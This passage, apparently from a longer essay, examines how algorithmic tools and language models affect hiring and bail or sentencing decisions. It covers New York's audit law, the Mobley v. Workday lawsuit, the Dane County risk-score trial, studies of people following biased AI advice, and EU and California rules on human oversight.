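This is better evidence than a simulation can provide, because real applicants were hired and their interviewers were assigned at random. The three increases are relative to all applicants. The company filled more jobs without any visible loss in quality. Starts and one-month stays rose by almost the same amount, so new employees interviewed by the tool were about as likely to last the month as those interviewed by a human.

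The result doesn't carry over to CV screening, however. The AI gathered information and people judged it, so the experiment didn't test a model's own definition of a good candidate. Staying in a call centre job for only a month is also a modest measure of merit, and applicants for a senior post might be less willing to talk to a machine.

### New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, was an early attempt to make employers check their software. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine it every year. The auditor calculates the adverse impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

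Requiring impact ratios for combinations of race and sex is useful because separate ratios for each can miss a disparity. Suppose a tool advances 30 of 100 white men, 30 of 100 white women, 30 of 100 Black men and 20 of 100 Black women. The ratio is 0.83 for women and 0.83 for Black applicants, so both pass the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. For Black women the ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67, which falls below it.

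But the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, and it doesn't have to disclose whether the tool's scores are related to how well people work. Employers also decide for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough for the law to apply. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. An outsider can't tell whether the rest were breaking the law, because some may have used no such tool or concluded that theirs didn't count.

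Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day, but the city has seldom had occasion to impose one. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, whereas the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. A system that depends on complaints is likely to miss most violations, because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved.

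### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, who is Black, is over 40 and has disabilities, sued Workday for discrimination in 2023, in the most important American lawsuit over hiring software. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that some rejections came within hours.

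Mobley's case relies mainly on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims go ahead. She found it plausible that employers had handed part of their traditional hiring role to Workday's software.

In May 2025, the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over that they could join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. Lin decided only that Mobley's allegations were substantial enough, and similar enough across applicants, for the others to be told about the case. She did not rule on whether Workday's software actually disadvantages older people, which she described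 as the critical issue still to be tried.

The order also describes one of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match. It extracts skills from the job posting and the applicant's documents, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". It therefore defines a good candidate as someone whose documents mention the skills in the posting. Workday maintains that its software considers only qualifications and never race or age. But an older applicant may describe the same skill in different words, and a posting may ask for skills that the job doesn't need. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs contend that Workday's products rely on historical hiring data, which would raise the same worry as Amazon's tool.

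In June 2026, Lin let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the software there, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She also allowed a claim that the software can infer poor health from signs such as medical leave. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July she refused Workday's request for an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

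In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability, which could include millions of people. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked her to break up the group of 15,000. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions, that each one configures the software differently, and that there is no evidence the disputed features ever scored most of the people who joined. Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

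That last argument would be strong if the two sets of employers and jobs were comparable, but applicants' recollections can't establish whether they were. The records the plaintiffs obtained don't contain applicants' ages, according to Workday, so their expert did not analyse age. Without ages, nobody can calculate an adverse impact ratio for older applicants, and the central factual question in the age claim remains unanswered more than three years after Mobley sued.

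The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, supported Mobley early in the case. In April 2025, however, President Trump ordered it and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The order doesn't prevent private applicants from suing, so cases like Mobley's now matter more.

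Lin is due to hear both sides on 9 March 2027. If the plaintiffs prove that the software disadvantages older applicants, Workday can defend against the age claim by showing that its scores reflect a reasonable factor other than age. That defence would require Workday to explain in court why a "strong" match makes someone a better candidate.

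## People who decide with a machine's advice

Workday argues that employers, not its software, decide whom to hire. Courts that use risk scores likewise say that judges make the decisions. According to this defence, the machine only advises, and a person will catch its mistakes. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

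The defence succeeds only if people reject the machine's bad advice and follow its good advice. A person who follows all of the advice adds nothing to the machine's decision, while ignoring all of it makes the machine pointless.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the tool that gave Frank his two scores of 4. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners, the officials who decide on bail, saw the scores and a recommendation in a randomly chosen half of first hearings and decided without them in the rest. A commissioner could demand cash bail or accept a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying anything.

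Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data:

| | Commissioner without the PSA (943 cases) | Commissioner with the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, as the PSA recommended | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Signature bond, though the PSA recommended bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail, though the PSA recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
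| Cash bail, as the PSA recommended | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Seeing the recommendation raised agreement with it from about 70% to 75.5%. The share of defendants who had to post cash bail hardly changed (25.2% and 25.6%), whereas following every recommendation would have required cash bail for about 36%.

It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because nobody knows how a person who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. This is known as the selective labels problem. Random assignment partly solves it, since both halves should contain about the same share of people whom police would rearrest after a signature bond.

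Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants. Without the scores, commissioners give 750 people a signature bond and police rearrest 150 of them. With the scores, they give 740 people a signature bond and police rearrest 140. In both halves 600 harmless people got a signature bond, so the scores led to no extra needless bail, but commissioners demanded bail from ten more people who would have been rearrested. In general:

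change in mistakes = change in signature bonds followed by rearrest − change in signature bonds not followed by rearrest

Here that is −10 − 0, or ten fewer mistakes, even though the total number of mistakes in each half remains unknown.

In the real data, the scores made no significant difference to either kind of mistake, whether the outcome was a new arrest, a new arrest for a violent crime or a missed court date.

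No defendant in the trial had his bail set by the PSA alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate a range for how well it would have performed. The missing outcomes affect that range only where the PSA recommended a signature bond and the commissioner demanded cash. The PSA alone would have imposed substantially more needless bail than the commissioners, and would not clearly have released fewer risky people. For new arrests, they find that the commissioner alone is the better choice if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in an arrest. Below that ratio, which includes the view that a harmful release is the worse mistake, the data don't show which is better. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any ratio they tried.

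They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, which also recommended more needless bail than the commissioners imposed. A newer model might do better, but it would still lack what a commissioner learns at the hearing.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which show that the scores changed decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrests, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score and 58% when she didn't. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But 28% of defendants in the first half of the trial had a new arrest before their case ended, against 27% in the second, and there was no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

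Griffin and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. The PSA may not have sorted people well in Dane County, where defendants with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail may also have little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not on cash bail, or on low bail but not on high bail. If so, even perfect advice could have prevented few offences or missed court dates. This also qualifies Ben-Michael and colleagues' results, because they count cash bail as the right decision for anyone who would be rearrested after a signature bond, even if cash bail would not have prevented the rearrest.

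The result falls far short of the large cut in crime that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated for New York. It doesn't refute them, because their simulation used much more information and jailed people according to the model's predictions, without needing a judge to agree. But a county that buys a risk score gets something closer to the Wisconsin arrangement.

### Kentucky and Virginia

Advice can also lose its effect over time. In the months after Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in bail decisions, the share of people released without having to post bail rose 13 percentage points. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," the legal scholar Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020). Her article *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* criticizes both sides of the debate for arguing for years with virtually no evidence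 about what happens when courts adopt these tools.

Virginia introduced risk scores into the sentencing of nonviolent offenders in the early 2000s, hoping to keep many low-risk people out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders who scored just below the cut-off for recommending a lighter sentence with those just above it. Since people with such similar scores are nearly alike, a sudden change in sentencing at the cut-off shows the effect of the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

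So judges paid attention to the scores, though they diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion from jail or prison. The scores shifted punishment from low-risk offenders to high-risk ones without reducing the total, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Age explains part of this, because judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. The scores raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. The rise would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac infer that some of what earlier researchers counted as judges' prediction mistakes was probably deliberate mercy. In the version published in 2024, they calculate that strictly following the tool would have put fewer people behind bars overall but led to longer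 sentences for the young. Courts would still have to choose between those results if the tool were more accurate.

Judges' freedom to depart from the scores protected 20-year-olds, but it also let judges make exceptions along racial lines. Statewide, the scores had no detectable effect on racial disparities, but in the courts that seemed to rely on them most, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

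Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, yet sentences for these offenders fell after its introduction. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends hurts a judge more than jailing someone harmless, so a low score may have given them political cover to be lenient. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews in four large American criminal courts, describes other judges who cited scores selectively at pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. A defendant reading the transcript can't tell whether the score influenced the judge or she mentioned it only because it supported what she already wanted to do.

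How much a score matters depends on the judge. *Judging Risk* finds that Virginia judges vary widely in their use of scores and disagree about whether they should use them at all.

### Recruiters with a biased adviser

Scores change judges' decisions only modestly, perhaps because judges have long experience and settled aims. People without either seem much easier to influence. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 participants to choose candidates for a job with the help of a simulated AI system. Each participant saw two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and one unqualified candidate, included to disguise the study's purpose. The simulated systems had racial preferences of varying strength.

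Participants showed little bias when choosing without recommendations, but when they saw the system's recommendations they copied its bias, choosing the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, according to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026). Wilson told the University of Washington that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

The 90% figure is a maximum, and it comes from an experiment whose participants would not have to work with a bad hire. They also had little reason to resist the system's advice, since the candidates it favoured were qualified too. But employers often face the same situation, because a shortlist usually contains several people who could do the job. A recruiter who follows the software's advice and picks a good white candidate over an equally good Black one has made a choice that looks reasonable on its own. The bias shows only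 across hundreds of choices, and a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot detect it. Human review is therefore a poor safeguard against this kind of error, though it may work well against obvious ones, such as Amazon's recommendations of unqualified people.

Wilson and colleagues found that under some conditions the machine's recommendations swayed even participants who thought them poor or unimportant. An employer therefore can't rely on recruiters' own accounts to establish that they decide independently.

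### Moral advice

Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl reported a similar blind spot in 2023. ChatGPT had given them inconsistent answers about whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. They showed 767 Americans an answer arguing one way or the other, then asked them to judge a runaway-trolley dilemma. Participants' verdicts shifted towards the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, but 80% said they would have reached the same verdict without it.

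That version of ChatGPT is long obsolete, but the finding is mainly about the people who read its advice. In a 2025 follow-up paper, the same researchers found that advice without reasons influenced people about as much as advice with reasons. This was also true when they attributed the advice to a human moral adviser. They suggest that people take advice as an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, chatbots haven't created this weakness but do make advice easier to get.

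Few people have firm views about trolleys, and the participants had nothing at stake. They might be less easily swayed about their own mother's care home. Still, moral advice is harder to check than a prediction. A commissioner can eventually find out whether the defendant came to court, but someone who took bad moral advice may never see evidence that it was bad. If her own judgement has already moved towards the chatbot's, she can't use it as an independent check. Participants in earlier experiments rated such advice highly, but a high opinion of the advice is not much of a check either.

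### A language model as the judge

Some lawyers have asked whether a model could decide the case itself. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had put to 31 US federal judges. The experiment's four versions vary in whether the defendant comes across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision fits precedent.

GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent but not on sympathy, which did influence the human judges. GPT-4o behaved more like law students who had taken part in the same experiment, and Posner and Saran could not make it decide more like a judge by changing the prompt. Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions, so their decisions are fairly weak evidence about judges in general.

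A Washington Post column, which the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* reproduces in part, suggests that the result exposes either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom. On the first reading, the model did what judges swear to do, because two people who did the same thing should get the same verdict, and a defendant shouldn't fare worse because he is hard to like. Sympathy also tends to go to people who resemble the judge.

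On the other reading, the judges were practising what Aristotle called equity, the correction of a general rule in a case its makers didn't foresee. Precedents can be harsh or out of date, and a judge's discomfort at applying one may be the first sign that it is. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary posted on a Columbia Law School blog, Posner and Saran favour using AI to support human judges rather than to replicate them.

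The experiment can't show which of the two readings is right, because it shows that sympathy moved the judges but not whether they had a reason they would apply to the next defendant. Equity requires such a reason, and a judge who lets off a likeable man without being able to say what the rule overlooked in his case has only done him a favour. Here, the researchers chose sympathetic details that were legally irrelevant, so consistency seems the better reading. It would be a much worse one if the precedent itself were unjust.

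Newer models appear to be at least as rule-bound. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran asked GPT-5 which state's law governs a car accident, a different problem taken from an experiment with 61 federal judges. GPT-5 followed the law every time, while the judges did so about half the time. The result is impressive as legal work and extends the earlier finding to a second problem, but it doesn't show whether a model would recognise a case that calls for an exception.

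*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) makes the stronger claim that models may be more accurate than judges at sentencing, because every model it tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. That doesn't follow, since the average sentence may not be the just one. Suppose three judges give two, four and six years for the same crime. Their average is four years, and their sentences differ from it by 1.3 years on average. A model that gives four and a half years is only half a year from the average, but if the just sentence is two years, the most lenient judge is right and the model is off by two and a half years. Such a model could still make sentencing more uniform, which has value for defendants whose sentences now depend on which judge they get.

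A more modest proposal is that judges consult language models for evidence of what ordinary people take a legal text to mean. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, call the proposal's promise of objectivity false. The judge still chooses the model and the wording of the question, and such details can change a model's answer, as Oh and Demberg showed with 16 prompts. A judge who wants a particular meaning could keep rephrasing the question until the model gives it.

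### Who has to give reasons

Suppose a commissioner demands $500 from Frank, who can't pay, and he asks why. If she says he missed a court date last year, he can tell her that he was in hospital. But if she says he scored 4, he can't dispute anything until he knows what went into the score. A person who loses his liberty, or a job, arguably deserves reasons he can contest and someone who has to answer for them if they are bad. Imai (2025), who worked on the Dane County trial, raised the need for accountability in a talk on that research, also called *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, saying that people may want to hold "someone, rather than something, accountable".

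Defenders of the tools reply that human decisions are rarely so open. Recruiters seldom tell anyone why they rejected a CV. Judges can be inconsistent, as the New York studies found, and a judge's stated reason may not be her real one. The PSA's table is published, so Frank can see that his missed court date added two points. He can contest an entry in that table more easily than a commissioner's hunch.

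This is a good reply for the PSA but a bad one for COMPAS, whose owner keeps its method secret. But even from a published table, Frank can learn only how he got his score, not why someone with a 4 should have to pay. Local officials decided that when they drew up the chart of recommendations. None of them is at the hearing, and the commissioner who is there can say that she only followed the chart.

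A judge's stated reasons are useful even when they aren't the whole truth. An appeal court can reject bad reasons, and judges can't make some decisions because they would have to write down a defensible reason for them. Recruiters usually don't have to do this, so software compares more favourably with humans in hiring than in court.

Keeping a person in charge can make accountability worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system she barely controls. A commissioner who overrides a high score and releases someone who then commits a violent crime will have to explain why she ignored the warning. If she follows the score and jails a harmless man, nobody will find out that he was harmless. She therefore has a strong reason to follow high scores, even if the rules let her disagree.

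### What the law requires

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing but tried to ensure that judges still made the decision. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge cited his high scores when sentencing him to six years in prison, and Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a secret formula. The court ruled against him but held that a score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must give other reasons sufficient to support the sentence. Reports that contain scores must warn judges that the formula is secret and that studies have questioned how such tools classify minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

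These limits are weaker than they sound. A judge who relied on the score can nearly always cite the offender's criminal record as an independent reason, even though the score is partly based on that record. The warnings help only if people can discount advice they have been told to doubt, which the participants in Wilson and colleagues' study didn't always manage to do.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a statute authorises. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A separate directive governs police and criminal courts.

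An employer could try to get around the word "solely" by paying someone to click "approve", but the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use to decide on loans. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells candidate scores, though someone would have to prove how heavily employers rely on them. In February 2025, in another credit-check case, the court added that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of how the system used their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. That November the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make automated decisions easier to justify under a contract, even where a person could have made them.

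The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating the person who checks the machine's advice. It classes most tools for selecting job applicants, and tools that help courts apply the law, as high-risk. Whoever oversees such a system must have the training and authority to override it, and the system's design must help them understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act also gives people affected by such decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them for these uses until 2 December 2027.

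These requirements are sensible, and the right to an explanation would give Grace something few recruiters offer now. The requirement that reviewers be aware of automation bias is weak because awareness is a state of mind. A regulator could test reviewers by inserting some bad recommendations and counting how many they reject, but an employer can comply on paper by running a training course.

By early September 2026, California's legislature had sent the governor SB 947, which would stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers (CDF Labor Law, *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger*, 2026). If an employer relied primarily on such a system, a person would have to review and corroborate the decision (*The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, posted by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026). Workers could also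 find out that the employer had used the system and ask to see the data behind the decision.

Requiring corroboration is a better test than requiring approval, because the reviewer has to find support for the dismissal outside the software's output. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version of SB 947 in 2025. HR Dive reports that he objected to its imposing notification duties on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". That version also covered hiring. SB 947 covers only people who already have a job, so it would not help an applicant whom the software had ranked too low for a recruiter to notice.
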